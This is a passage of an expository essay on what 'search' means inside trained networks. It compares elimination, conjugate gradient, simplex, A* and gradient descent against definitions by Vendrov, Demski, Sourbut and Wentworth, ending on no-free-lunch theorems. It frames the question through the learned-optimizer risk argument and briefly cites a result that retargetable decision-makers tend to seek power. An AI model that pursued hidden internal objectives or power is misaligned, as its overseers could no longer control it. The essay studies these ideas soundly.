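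The count can also miss search that does happen. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) counts only evaluations of f and places no limit on the algorithm's time or memory. This makes sense when each evaluation is a physical experiment or a slow simulation. But an algorithm could build its own model of f and compare millions of candidates on that model between queries, and the count would include none of those comparisons.

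### An iterative method that finishes

The conjugate gradient method is hard to classify as either direct solution or search. NIST's *Methods of Conjugate Gradients for Solving Linear Systems*, a short history by Dianne O'Leary, describes two kinds of algorithm commonly used for linear systems around 1950. One kind, including Gauss elimination, modified a table of coefficients and finished after a known amount of work. The other produced estimates that converged on the solution, often slowly, but were usable if the human "computers" ran out of time. The ideal was an algorithm that would finish after a known amount of work and also produce usable estimates along the way.

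Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel found one. Hestenes and Stiefel (1952), in *Methods of Conjugate Gradients for Solving Linear Systems*, call it "an iterative method which terminates in at most n steps", where n is the number of unknowns and there are no rounding errors. On the worked example it goes as follows:

1. Start at (0, 0) and move in the direction of steepest descent, (3, 5). The best step length is 34/123, as in the exact line search above, and leads to about (0.829, 1.382).
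2. Choose a second direction that won't undo the progress made along the first. Here it is (−18, 11). Moving that way keeps the slope of f along (3, 5) at zero.
3. Move to the lowest point in the new direction. This is (0.8, 1.4), the exact answer.

With two unknowns, there are at most two directions that don't interfere with each other in this way, so after two steps nothing is left to improve.

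Hestenes and Stiefel then showed something more surprising, which is that Gauss elimination belongs to the same family. (It differs from the Gauss-Jordan version mainly in how it finishes.) If the directions come from the coordinate axes instead of the slopes, the method becomes elimination. Elimination therefore has an implicit sequence of estimates of its own, and f falls at each one:

| Step | Gradient descent | Conjugate gradient | Elimination (implicit) |
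|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0), f = 0 | (0, 0), f = 0 | (0, 0), f = 0 |
| 1 | (1.2, 2), f = −3.76 | (0.829, 1.382), f ≈ −4.699 | (1.5, 0), f = −2.25 |
| 2 | (0.64, 1.12), f = −4.512 | (0.8, 1.4), f = −4.7 | (0.8, 1.4), f = −4.7 |

The 1.5 is already there in the row operations, as the right-hand side of row 1 after the first division.

It would still be a stretch to call Gauss-Jordan elimination an iterative search. Elimination never uses (1.5, 0) as an answer, and stopping there would be pointless. Hestenes and Stiefel even construct cases in which every implicit estimate except the last is farther from the solution than the one before. Still, the result shows that the same arithmetic can be accurately described either as rewriting equations or as going downhill. The calculation alone may therefore not be enough to tell which of these a trained network does, for instance a transformer trained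 to solve regression problems.

In practice, people may run the conjugate gradient method for more or fewer than n steps. Rounding errors usually prevent it from reaching the exact solution in n steps, so Hestenes and Stiefel advise continuing if the error is still too large. Stopping early can also be useful, as with a system of 106 equations mentioned in NIST's history, for which 90 iterations gave a sufficiently accurate answer.

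### Corners and pivots

The *simplex method* for linear programming is an awkward case for a different reason. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* credits the method to George Dantzig in 1947. (Lewis and colleagues warn that it is different from a well-known direct search method also called "simplex".) Suppose we want to maximize 3x + 2y when x is at most 3, x + y is at most 4, and neither variable is negative. The allowed region has corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), and a linear objective on such a region always reaches its maximum at a corner.

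The simplex method starts at (0, 0), where the objective is 0. Each unit of x would add 3 and each unit of y only 2, so it increases x as far as the constraints allow and reaches (3, 0), with a value of 9. Increasing y still raises the objective, so it moves to (3, 1), with a value of 11. Moving along either edge from there would lower the objective, so the method stops.

This exact method resembles search because it visits one complete answer after another, and the number of corners it visits isn't fixed in advance. But it never needed to evaluate (0, 4), and didn't, because adding twice the constraint x + y ≤ 4 to the constraint x ≤ 3 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so no allowed point can do better than 11. The guarantee comes from the structure of the problem, not from comparing the corners. Newell and Simon made much the same point when they wrote that in linear programming the search does not branch.

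Gauss-Jordan elimination can also involve comparing rows. Willison's version accepts any row with a nonzero entry in the current column, but numerical software usually scans the column for the entry with the largest absolute value, a step called *pivoting*, because dividing by small numbers can magnify rounding errors. In the example, the first column contains 2 and 1, so pivoting leaves the row starting with 2 on top.

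This has the form of a comparison between candidates, but the candidates are rows rather than possible answers, and their scores are unrelated to f. In exact arithmetic, every permissible choice leads to the same solution. If a scan like this were enough to make a procedure a search, any program that finds the largest number in a list would also be a search.

### A system without an objective

The equations 2x + y = 3 and x + 3y = 5 can also come from a problem that involves no minimization. Suppose two coffees and a tea cost $3, and one coffee and three teas cost $5. Elimination uses the same four row operations to find that a coffee costs $0.80 and a tea costs $1.40. The equations involve an objective only when someone interprets them as the condition for the minimum of a bowl-shaped function.

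One can test this by trying to minimize −f, which turns the bowl upside down. This function has no minimum, since it falls forever in every direction. Grid search would return (0, 0), the best of its 121 points, and gradient descent would move away from (0.8, 1.4) without limit. Elimination would solve the same equations with all the signs reversed and return (0.8, 1.4) again, although that point is now the maximum. The conjugate gradient formulas would also return it. What makes lower values of f better is therefore in the earlier step, where someone takes the slopes of f and checks that the surface curves upward, rather than in the elimination procedure.

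A single program could do both steps for any bowl-shaped quadratic, taking its slopes and solving the equations. Its input would be an explicit objective, and it would return the best-scoring answer without comparing any candidates. The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective, and this program seems to have only the objective, at least if "search" is meant in the narrow sense.

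### How usable the line is

Most methods clearly either evaluate trial answers or compute from the problem's structure. Grid search, direct search and local search evaluate trial answers. Gauss-Jordan elimination computes from the structure, despite its pivots and implicit estimates, so ordinary usage in numerical mathematics supports Vendrov here. Conjugate gradient and simplex do some of both. They produce a sequence of trial answers, but they calculate where to go next, and the problem's structure guarantees that they finish.

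The distinction between direct solution and search has little to do with generality, although the two are connected. The theorem about the cube shows that, for a very broad class of functions, methods that learn about a function only from its values need a huge number of trials in the worst case. So a solver that is general in Wentworth's sense but tries few candidates has to get information from the structure of each problem it receives. Elimination can do this because all linear systems share one simple structure. It is much less obvious how far a single method could do it for problems as varied as the ones people solve.

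## Search as comparing candidates

Vendrov's definition replaces the division between computing an answer and trying out answers with a scale, on which a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. The central counterexample in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* is a thermostat, which evaluates no candidates.

The best argument for this definition is that one can check whether a program meets it by looking at the program's mechanism. Just before A* finished on the four-town map, its frontier held three routes: S-A-B-G with a score of 5, S-B with 6 and S-A-G with 7. If someone had changed the 7 to a 1 in the program's memory at that moment, A* would have taken S-A-G off the frontier next, found that it ends at the goal, and returned it. So the program stores alternatives and scores them, and its output depends on how the scores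 compare. Changing a coefficient halfway through Gauss-Jordan elimination would spoil the result, but that program has no other answer in memory to return.

An investigator who found scores like A*'s inside a network could try to work out what they measure, and so identify the objective that Hubinger's argument depends on.

### How much of the work the comparing does

Counting candidates is a rough measure, and Vendrov didn't always use it. A commenter suggested that a network might run a few steps of gradient descent internally while producing an answer. Vendrov replied that five such steps over a billion parameters, followed by an action, would not be very search-like. Vendrov argued that the steps would supply only "a tiny fraction of the optimization pressure", and that most of it would come from whatever set up the starting point and the error signal.

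That reply is about how much the comparing contributes, not how many candidates there are. *Searching for Search* measures optimization in bits. A process that narrows 2^N possibilities down to one does N bits of optimization, and one can then ask where those bits come from. Picking the best of the 121 grid points on the quadratic used earlier takes about 6.9 bits, all from comparing. That figure doesn't include the earlier decision to look only between 0 and 2.

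Vendrov later loosened the definition in another direction while discussing AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. AlphaZero evaluates tens of thousands of positions before it moves. Its policy network suggests moves directly and is trained to imitate the results of the full search. Vendrov expected that the policy network alone was not searching, but wasn't sure. A commenter thought it definitely was searching, and wondered whether Vendrov simply meant iterating through solutions and picking a good one. Vendrov said no, and explained that the term meant roughly that a system "behaves (especially off the training distribution) as if it's iterating over solutions".

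This gives up much of what made the definition attractive. On any ordinary bowl-shaped quadratic, elimination behaves exactly as if it had tried every point and kept the lowest, so it would count as search, a result Vendrov had called strange. The difference shows only when the bowl is upside down and elimination returns the highest point. Whether a system counts as searching would then depend on how unusual a test it is given. Vendrov credited the "as if" reading to Demski's term "selection", but Demski's account is mostly about what happens inside a process.

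### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to "Risks from Learned Optimization". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski thought this measure conflated two kinds of process, because the "space of possibilities" is a different sort of thing in each.

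In *selection*, the process can produce any of the possibilities and get feedback on it. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a trial answer at random and usually keeps the better version. Trying one answer doesn't affect how good the others are, and only the final output matters.

*Control* involves a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile adjusts its fins in response to sensor readings, but it flies only one of the paths it could have taken. Each adjustment affects the outcome and limits what the missile can do next.

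Selection is therefore much easier to measure. We can compare the output of simulated annealing with an answer drawn at random from the same list. For the missile, we would first have to decide which flights were possible and what an unguided missile would have done. We may even have to infer the missile's goal, since a controller need not represent its goal anywhere.

Demski goes through a series of cases from inanimate objects to agents. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it when it is too high or too low. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but a similar device could have many sensors and many kinds of correction, with no single part that represents the target. Demski thinks of plants as very complex devices of this sort.

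A guided missile may even keep a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski supposes that it plans using explicit formulae, though he is unsure how actual missiles work. Such a missile would have no goal under the 2019 definition, even though it represents an objective and reasons explicitly about how to achieve it. This is awkward for the narrow sense of search. The missile is in the same position as a program that takes a quadratic as input, works out its slopes and solves for the minimum.

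A chess program is a controller during the game because it cannot take back its moves. But it examines many alternatives before choosing each move, so the controller contains a selection process. Demski calls this the best way we know to build very powerful controllers and agrees that the result fits the 2019 definition. But Demski suspects that things become "agent-like" before this stage.

The nesting can also go the other way. A good search algorithm has to decide which option to evaluate next, and each decision matters because every evaluation takes time. Demski regards this as control. A simple example is how A* chooses which route to extend.

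### Trouble with each criterion

Demski had no precise definition of the two clusters, and tried several ways of getting one.

The first was the quality of feedback. If evaluating options is effortless, a system can check every one and return the best. If evaluation is infeasible, the system has to do well on its only attempt, which is pure control. Some cases don't fit this scale. Stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that developers use, only estimates the slopes from a sample of the data, and chess programs can't find out the true value of most moves. Demski still considers both of them selection, and a thermostat is still a controller even if its thermometer is perfect.

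The *multi-armed bandit* is a problem for the idea that selection differs from control because choices in selection don't affect later ones. In this problem, a player faces a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds and wants to win as much as possible. Pulling one lever doesn't change the odds on any machine, yet Demski considers this a control problem because the player really loses money while learning which machines are bad.

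That example suggests a third criterion. In selection only the end result matters, while in control the results along the way matter too. Demski thought this was the best of the definitions so far. But evolution by natural selection is obviously selection, and it doesn't work in isolation and then deliver a final product.

Finally, Demski considered whether selection and control are kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. On this view, calling something selection describes how it works internally, while calling it control describes how well it performs in its environment. We can analyze a chess program either way. Demski finished the essay "still somewhat confused".

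These difficulties are less serious for the narrow sense of search than they may seem. To search in this sense, a system only has to produce alternatives and choose among them by evaluating them, which is the internal half of Demski's contrast. A program that plays the slot machines typically keeps an average payoff for each machine and compares the averages, so it is a controller that also compares candidates. Showing that a system is a controller therefore doesn't show that it isn't searching. Vendrov's thermostat is a counterexample because it considers no alternatives, not because it controls something.

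### Proposals that can fail

Oliver Sourbut, who had objected that Wentworth's definition takes in matrix inversion, has a version of the narrow sense that doesn't depend so much on numbers. Sourbut (2022), in *Deliberation Everywhere*, divides decision-making into three parts:

- *proposal*, which generates candidates;
- *promotion*, which raises some candidates and lowers others by some criterion;
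- *action*, which carries the result into the world.

A system that only ever has one proposal, such as a thermostat, merely reacts. "Proper deliberation", which is generally what Sourbut means by search, needs more than one proposal.

The scheme sometimes gives different results from Demski's. Sourbut argues that climbing plants deliberate, at least weakly. Their tendrils spread in several directions, test the available support and light, and grow or coil where conditions are good. An ant colony does something similar with foraging paths, although no individual ant needs to compare anything.

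The hard case is matrix inversion for least squares. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Sourbut called it a powerful heuristic and not search proper. Peter Barnett and Ian McKenzie had coined the term "God-level heuristic" for methods with such a solid mathematical justification. But Sourbut thought that a person who uses the method may well be searching. Such a person

1. notices the relevant features of the problem;
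2. remembers that matrix inversion solves problems of this type (the proposal);
3. thinks "yes, this will work" (the promotion);
4. does the calculation.

A practiced enough reasoner gets this right with a single proposal. The process still counts as search because the reasoner could have thought of other methods, or noticed at the third step that the problem had too many dimensions for inversion to be practical.

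This improves on counting candidates, because an expert whose first idea is good can still be searching. But it is hard to reconcile with *Deliberation Everywhere*, which defines a reaction as having exactly one proposal. The comment is easier to defend if it requires an evaluation that could reject the proposal, whether or not it ever does. Watching the system solve one problem may then no longer be enough to show that it searches. Someone would have to give it a bad proposal and see whether it rejects it.

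Having alternatives and scores can't be sufficient either, or too many systems would count as searching. Sourbut allows that an image classifier could arguably count, since its last stage scores every category and picks one. A classifier with a thousand categories would then compare more candidates than a chess master who looks at a hundred lines of play. Hubinger and colleagues gave ordinary image classifiers as examples of systems that generally do not optimize. One could exclude them by requiring that the scores come from working out something about each candidate, such as where a move would lead. That seems reasonable, but it is an extra condition that isn't explicit in Vendrov's definition or Sourbut's.

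### Whether gradient descent compares anything

Everyone in this debate uses gradient descent as an example, but they disagree about how to classify it. Vendrov considers it central to search, and Demski puts it firmly with selection. According to Sourbut, a single step of gradient descent is a reaction, because the slopes give only one proposed direction and the algorithm takes it. Repeating the step makes a controller that moves toward lower scores.

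The same dispute came up again in 2026, when Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* distinguished processes that predict how to reach an outcome from processes that select for it, and listed gradient descent as selective. A commenter objected that the other examples involve culling part of a varied population, whereas gradient descent has "no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition, really".

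The quadratic shows that this objection is correct about the basic algorithm. With a step size of 0.6 instead of the earlier 0.4, gradient descent goes from (0, 0), where f is 0, to (1.8, 3), where f is 1.74, and then to (−0.36, −0.48), where f is about 4.13. Each step makes the result worse, but the procedure doesn't detect this because it uses only the slopes and never compares values of f. It returns its last point even when an earlier one was better, so it doesn't literally fit Vendrov's definition of a process that evaluates candidates "before returning the best one".

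One reply to the objection was to view gradient descent as a contest among all possible small steps, with the slopes determining the winner. Trial and error with small enough steps does have the same average direction as gradient descent. Suppose an algorithm at (0, 0) tries a tiny step in a random direction and keeps it only if f falls. About half the directions lower f, and they form a half-circle centered on the direction of steepest descent. The sideways parts of these steps cancel on average, so the average accepted step points in the direction of steepest descent and is 2/π, or about 64%, as long as a single step.

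It is much less efficient when there are many parameters. In d dimensions, the useful fraction of an accepted step is about √(2/(πd)), or roughly one part in 40,000 for a billion parameters. Sourbut makes a similar point about natural selection, which uses far more resources than gradient descent to get comparable results. Gradient descent's proposals are so much better than natural selection's that it can do without the evaluation natural selection performs.

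The reply shows that two procedures have similar results, but the narrow sense of search is supposed to be about mechanisms. So the commenter has the stronger argument, though only for the plain algorithm. A line search that works by trial and error does reject candidates, and so do developers who train several networks from different random starting points and keep the best one.

On a looser reading, plain gradient descent still counts as search, because it produces a series of trial answers and gets feedback on each, which is most of what Demski requires for selection. Vendrov probably had this reading in mind. Its advantage is that the base optimizer in the risk argument remains a searcher. But it makes "comparing candidates" a slightly misleading description, and a network that refined one answer over many layers might qualify without holding two answers at once.

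### Partial answers and poems

A* raises a different problem about what the candidates are candidates for. If its partial routes count, it is hard to know what to exclude. *Searching for Search* points out that people often search over constraints instead of solutions. A chess player may look for threats, knowing that any successful plan must deal with them. The player is then comparing threats and need not list any moves or plans.

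Comparison can also happen one level down, where it is easy to miss. Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's essay, considered a shopper who asks a computer which stores are open at a certain time. The shopper gets the answer without comparing anything, but the computer presumably checks the stores in a database one by one. Wentworth replied that trying things out is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in making it small. That may be true, but it implies that a system can compare candidates without owing much of its ability to the comparison.

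The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an example in which even the small comparisons are hard to find. Someone writes a poem or a mathematical proof one line at a time, letting intuition suggest each line. The result is extremely specific, since almost no sequence of words is a good poem, yet Ngo doubted that the writer was searching the space of poems. "Selection" also seemed wrong to him, because it suggests choosing from a set that already exists, and nobody would say that a poet selects a poem. He wondered about calling it "design", which doesn't specify how the designing happens.

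Whether the poet is searching in the narrow sense depends on details that Ngo's example leaves out. A poet who rereads each line and sometimes crosses it out is proposing lines and evaluating them in a way that can reject them, so Sourbut's version counts this as search even on a day when the poet keeps every line. If the poet writes down each line as it comes to mind, without evaluating it, there is no search over lines, though the poet might still be unconsciously searching over words. Sourbut puts most AI systems that generate text or images in the same category as the poet who never revises, because they produce one output without considering others. If a person asks such a system for ten poems and keeps the best, the combined process is a search, even though the system does not search on its own.

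### Less search with more skill

The most serious problem with the definition appears when a system gets better at its task. The four-town map shows this clearly because the answer is S-A-B-G in every row below and only the guidance changes. In the last row, signposts mark the next road on the shortest route to G.

| Guidance | Routes built, counting the start | Routes that are not part of the answer |
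|---|---|---|
| A* with estimates of 0 everywhere | 8 | 4 |
| A* with the estimates used earlier | 6 | 2 |
| A correct signpost in every town | 4 | 0 |

The traveler with signposts is the least search-like of the three by Vendrov's measure, and also wastes the least effort. Vendrov accepted this, writing that an "infinitely efficient search is just optimal control", in which "you never even consider suboptimal actions". In the same discussion, Vendrov contrasted AlphaZero with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, which plays extremely well but very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

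A scale can consistently give perfect performance a score of zero. But finding little or no candidate comparison inside a system is then ambiguous, because a thermostat and a flawless planner could both produce that result. The absence of search would be reassuring only if the danger came from the comparing itself, and Vendrov granted that controllers could also be lethal at the limit of capability. The commenter who argued with Vendrov about AlphaZero was happy to accept the narrow meaning as a definition, but didn't think it very interesting for alignment that trained models would lack search in that sense.

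## Search as general problem solving

Wentworth's definition starts from what a system can do, not how it does it. Wentworth's essay opens with a LessWrong administrator known as Benito, whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad. Benito did most of these things decently despite doing them only once, so he can't have learned a separate method for each. Wentworth infers that people have some general ability to work out how to reach an arbitrary goal.

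Wentworth defines general-purpose search as turning a problem or goal into a plan. This definition leaves out gathering information, building models of the world and carrying out plans, so it is a little narrower than "general problem solving", the phrase Wentworth used in the exchange with Vendrov.

### A trip to the grocery store

Wentworth's main example of how such planning might work is someone deciding when and where to buy groceries. The person reasons roughly like this:

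1. There are a dozen stores around town, so one will probably be near wherever I am. The location can wait.
2. My calendar is full, so finding a free time is the hard part. I'll look at that first.
3. Frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so the free time should come just before I go home.
4. Given the time, I'll pick a store near wherever I'll be.

This person never draws up several complete trips and compares them. Wentworth calls the calendar a *taut* constraint, because it rules out most plans, and the location a *slack* one, because it rules out few. Dealing with the taut constraint first removes most of the possibilities, and details such as the exact route can wait.

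Suppose the week has 64 half-hour slots and there are 16 stores with 8 routes to each, which makes 8,192 (2^13) possible trips. In the terms of *Searching for Search*, settling on one trip takes 13 bits of optimization. If the calendar leaves only 4 slots free, checking it supplies 4 of those bits. Allowing for the frozen food narrows the 4 slots to one and supplies 2 more bits, picking the nearest store supplies 4, and picking a route supplies 3. The person makes 64 + 4 + 16 + 8 = 92 small checks instead of evaluating 8,192 whole trips.

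But this method still involves checking options, 92 in this case, as Leon Lang's example of a database of stores showed. Wentworth replies that most of the work is in making the problem small, because trial and error gets much worse as solutions make up a smaller fraction of the possibilities. The numbers above support that reply, since the person saves checks by adding 64, 4, 16 and 8 instead of multiplying the choices together. The savings also depend on the choices being nearly independent. If half the stores closed early and the roads jammed at certain hours, the person would have to consider times, stores and routes in combination, and the number of checks would climb back toward 8,192.

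*Searching for Search* adds a second way to shrink a problem, which is to describe it more compactly. Strong chess players remember a common arrangement of pawns as one unit instead of tracking each pawn, so they have fewer, more meaningful possibilities to consider. The advantage disappears when someone places the pieces at random, because the units match only positions that occur in real games.

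Wentworth describes the shopper's reasoning as typical and mostly subconscious, but offers no experimental evidence. His account is plausible for running errands, but people may plan differently in other situations. Lang pointed out that chess players sometimes list possible moves, evaluate them and look further into the best. Wentworth allowed for some of this, and claimed only that it doesn't account for most of the problem solving.

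### What evaluation is for

Vendrov's definition makes evaluating consequences part of the mechanism of search, while Wentworth treats it as a test applied from outside. Someone checks whether a search process works by taking the plan it returns, working out what would happen, and comparing the result with the goal that went in. The process itself may or may not evaluate consequences.

Gauss-Jordan elimination solves linear equations without checking whether the answer satisfies them. For the equations 2x + y = 3 and x + 3y = 5, it gives x = 0.8 and y = 1.4. Anyone can check this separately by substituting those values into the left-hand sides, which come to 3 and 5.

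Although this definition ignores the mechanism, it excludes the brick from the discussion of the 2019 definition. The brick perfectly maximizes an objective that someone wrote to fit it, but it takes no specification, so no one can give it a different goal and get different behavior. To apply the definition, an observer has to know where the specification goes in, which is easy for a route-finding program and may be very hard for a neural network.

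### Passing in a different goal

Wentworth thinks the most important property of general-purpose search is that it is *retargetable*, meaning that someone can change the goal it pursues without changing the rest of the machinery. Wentworth's example is A*, which accepts any start and end point on a map. Wentworth also hoped to use retargetability for alignment, by redirecting a model's search toward a goal its developers choose.

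Retargetability alone is a weak condition. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal definition for a decision procedure that takes a parameter θ and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. Write f(A | θ) for the probability that it chooses something in A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is one fixed way φ of rearranging parameters such that

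whenever f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ).

The condition is that the same rearrangement turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B. An example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings, in which the player dies to a ghost (set A) or reaches a cherry or an apple (set B). An agent that maximizes a utility function meets the condition, because swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry changes its choice. So does a device with a dial numbered 1 to 6 that picks the ghost on 1 and a fruit otherwise. Even an agent that picks an ending at random qualifies, because it favors the two fruits over the one ghost at every setting, so there are no settings that favor A to rearrange. An agent that always picks the ghost does not qualify.

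Turner and Tadepalli want a broad condition because they use it to prove tendencies across many kinds of decision-maker. The dial is not a search process in any ordinary sense, though. Wentworth's definition excludes it by requiring a plan that solves the given problem, and the dial's setting changes the outcome without specifying any problem. A general-purpose searcher has to respond to its goal and also be good at achieving it.

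### Handing on subproblems

Retargetability is useful within a search as well as to the user. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. This is also a route-finding problem, so the planner can call the same procedure with Sacramento as the end point, which is called *recursion*. On the four-town map, the shortest route from S to G consists of the shortest route from S to B (S-A-B, length 3) and the road from B to G (length 2), so calling one procedure twice could find both parts.

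The road example makes recursion look easier than it is, because driving to Sacramento doesn't change the remaining roads. According to *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, a later LessWrong essay, subgoals usually come with unstated constraints. For example, a baker who wants to make a chocolate cake but has no cocoa powder acquires the subgoal of getting some, but has to do so without ruining the eggs, the milk or the oven, because the cake needs those too.

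When the procedure calls itself on a subproblem, it must therefore pass on the constraints that protect the rest of the plan, along with the new target. Wentworth's definition allows this, since a problem specification may include constraints, and the frozen food in the grocery example already imposes one. But the essay leaves the exact form of these constraints as an open research problem, so its account of recursion in messy real-world planning is less developed than its account of route-finding.

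### Heuristics from dropped constraints

Efficient search usually needs heuristics, and most heuristics are specialized. Preferring places closer to the destination helps with driving but not with moderating debates. If every new task required new heuristics, general-purpose search would be either slow or not very general. The first of Wentworth's two answers is that a general method can produce heuristics on demand.

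The best-understood method is *problem relaxation*:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints.
2. Ignore most of them.
3. Solve the easier problem that remains.
4. Use its solution to guide work on the full problem.

Suppose the exit of a maze on squared paper is 3 squares east and 4 squares north of the start, and the shortest route takes 13 steps. Without the walls, a walker would need only 3 + 4 = 7 steps. If the walker could also move in a straight line instead of from square to square, the distance would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. A* can use either number as h, its estimate of the remaining distance, which it adds to the distance already covered. A program can calculate both estimates for any square without knowing the route.

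Such estimates are never too high. Every route that was legal with the constraints is still legal without them, so removing constraints can shorten the best route but can't lengthen it. A* needed this guarantee to safely skip the routes beginning S-B on the four-town map. But dropping more constraints lowers the estimate, so A* can typically skip fewer routes.

Lang doubted that "relax the problem" was a clear instruction, and thought that following it requires already having a natural way to break problems up. That seems right. A shopper could ignore the calendar and work out the shortest drive to a store, which is easy but nearly useless. Relaxation is a way to make heuristics once someone knows which constraints are taut, but finding those constraints takes knowledge of the surroundings.

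Wentworth's second answer is that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, "find a free time first" works for meetings, workouts, vacations and films as well as groceries. Similarly, *Searching for Search* notes that almost any long-distance trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, wherever the traveler is going. Wentworth's explanation is that an environment imposes the same constraints on everyone's plans, such as the laws of physics, human laws, and limited time and money, and that the same few constraints tend to obstruct many different goals. So a planner can learn one set of heuristics and reuse it.

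This holds better for rules than for stored numbers. On the four-town map, the estimates for trips to G were 4 from S, 3 from A, 2 from B and 0 from G. Suppose we now ask A* for a route from A to S, which are 1 apart, without changing the estimates. It scores A-S at 1 + 4 = 5 and A-B at 2 + 2 = 4, so it tries A-B first. Then it scores A-B-G at 4 + 0 = 4 and follows that route to a dead end before returning to A-S. With estimates of 0 everywhere, it would have taken A-S at once, so here the old estimates are worse than none. A program that computed straight-line distance from the coordinates of whatever destination it received would avoid this problem, because its rule depends on the environment and takes the goal as an input.

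### "Planning" as an alternative name

General problem solving takes a goal and produces a plan, so "general-purpose planning", a name TurnTrout proposed and then withdrew, seems to fit it better than "search". Wentworth defended associating "search" with algorithms like A* by saying that people design them by thinking about how a person would solve a problem more cleverly, then writing a program that does something similar.

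TurnTrout replied that this left him confused again about what the essay was arguing. His confusion is understandable, because Wentworth also listed breadth-first search, depth-first search and Monte Carlo tree search as algorithms the word "search" should bring to mind. All of them explore alternatives, as A* does when it ranks partial routes. A reader who thinks of these algorithms will probably think of comparing candidates, the idea Wentworth wanted to get away from. The word "planning" would at least have avoided that association.

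### Putting the generality clause to work

One objection is that the definition covers every way of solving a problem. Wentworth's reply relies entirely on one clause, "from a fairly broad range of possible problems/goals". Gauss-Jordan elimination is a good test of that clause because it doesn't compare candidate solutions but is arguably very general.

Linear systems turn up in many fields. Three small ones could all go to the same program:

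- *Regression.* Fitting a line y = a + bx to the points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 4) by least squares means solving 3a + 3b = 7 and 3a + 5b = 10. The answer is a ≈ 0.83 and b = 1.5.
- *Circuit analysis.* A 3-volt battery behind a 1-ohm resistor and a 5-volt battery behind a 2-ohm resistor both feed a shared 1-ohm resistor. The currents x and y from the batteries satisfy 2x + y = 3 and x + 3y = 5, the equations used earlier. They are 0.8 and 1.4 amps.
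- *Control.* A cart stands still on a frictionless track. One push changes its speed by x meters per second, and a second push, one second later, changes it by y. A second after that, the cart has moved 2x + y meters and its speed is x + y. To have it at rest 3 meters away, solve 2x + y = 3 and x + y = 0, which gives x = 3 and y = −3.

In the cart problem, elimination takes a goal and returns a plan of one push forward and an equal push back. The procedure is also retargetable. If we want the cart to end up 5 meters away and still moving at 1 meter per second, we replace 3 and 0 with 5 and 1, and elimination returns pushes of 4 and −3.

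It even has a counterpart to work that depends on the environment and not on the goal. The coefficients 2, 1, 1 and 1 come from the physics of the cart, and only the right-hand sides come from the goal. As Boyd and Vandenberghe explain in their material on linear algebra, a program can process the coefficients once, by factoring the matrix, and reuse the result for every new right-hand side. Factoring takes about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations for n unknowns, and each solution after that takes about 2n². With 1,000 unknowns, that is about 670 million operations once and 2 million for each further goal. Wentworth would probably count this as caching, which the essay treats as speeding a search up without steering it. (Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter, thought stored solutions and relaxed problems were the same trick, since both replace a hard problem with a related easy one.)

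Whether elimination passes now depends on whether one counts problems by field of application or by mathematical form. It is used in an enormous range of fields, but it handles only one mathematical kind of problem and couldn't find housing for 13 people. Wentworth's example doesn't settle which count to use. If A* is retargetable because it accepts any two points on a map, elimination has at least as good a claim, because it accepts any right-hand side and any coefficients that allow a unique solution. Both need someone to put the problem into the required form first. Sourbut was therefore right to suspect that the definition is slightly too general, since the clause as written either admits elimination or makes it hard to explain why A* should qualify.

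### No method is general over all problems

One might hope to avoid the counting question by reserving "general" for methods that work on everything. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that, for a large family of methods, nothing can meet that standard. Their theorem concerns algorithms that look for a good point in a finite set by querying a black box for the value at one point after another, never querying the same point twice. For any two such algorithms a₁ and a₂,

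Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sums run over every possible function f from the set to a finite list of values, and d is any particular sequence of m values that an algorithm might see. Averaged over all functions, then, every algorithm sees good values equally often and equally early. For someone looking for a maximum, an algorithm that always climbs does no better on average than one that always descends, or than random guessing.

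Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give an example with four points, each with value 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible functions. Suppose the aim is to find a 1. The first query succeeds on 8 of the 16 functions. Of the remaining 8, half have a 1 at whichever point is queried next, so every algorithm has succeeded on 12 of the 16 after two queries. Seeing a 0 at one point gives no information about the others, so an algorithm cannot use it to choose a better next point.

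Some algorithms can do better than others on average when some functions can't occur. If only the four functions with a single 1 can occur, any order of queries finds the 1 on the first, second, third and fourth query once each, for an average of 2.5 queries. But if the 1 is always at the first or second point, an algorithm that starts with those two points needs 1.5 queries on average, and one that leaves them until last needs 3.5. Igel and Toussaint describe the exact condition for a tie, which other researchers had proved. When all functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling the values among the points always gives a function in the set. The set of four functions meets this condition, but the set of two doesn't.

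Sets of realistic problems generally aren't closed under permutation either. Igel and Toussaint show that a set is not closed under permutation if the values at neighboring points never differ by the largest possible amount, or if no function in the set has the largest possible number of local minima. Most practical problems probably meet one of these conditions. Some algorithms can therefore do better than others on them, but the result doesn't show which ones.

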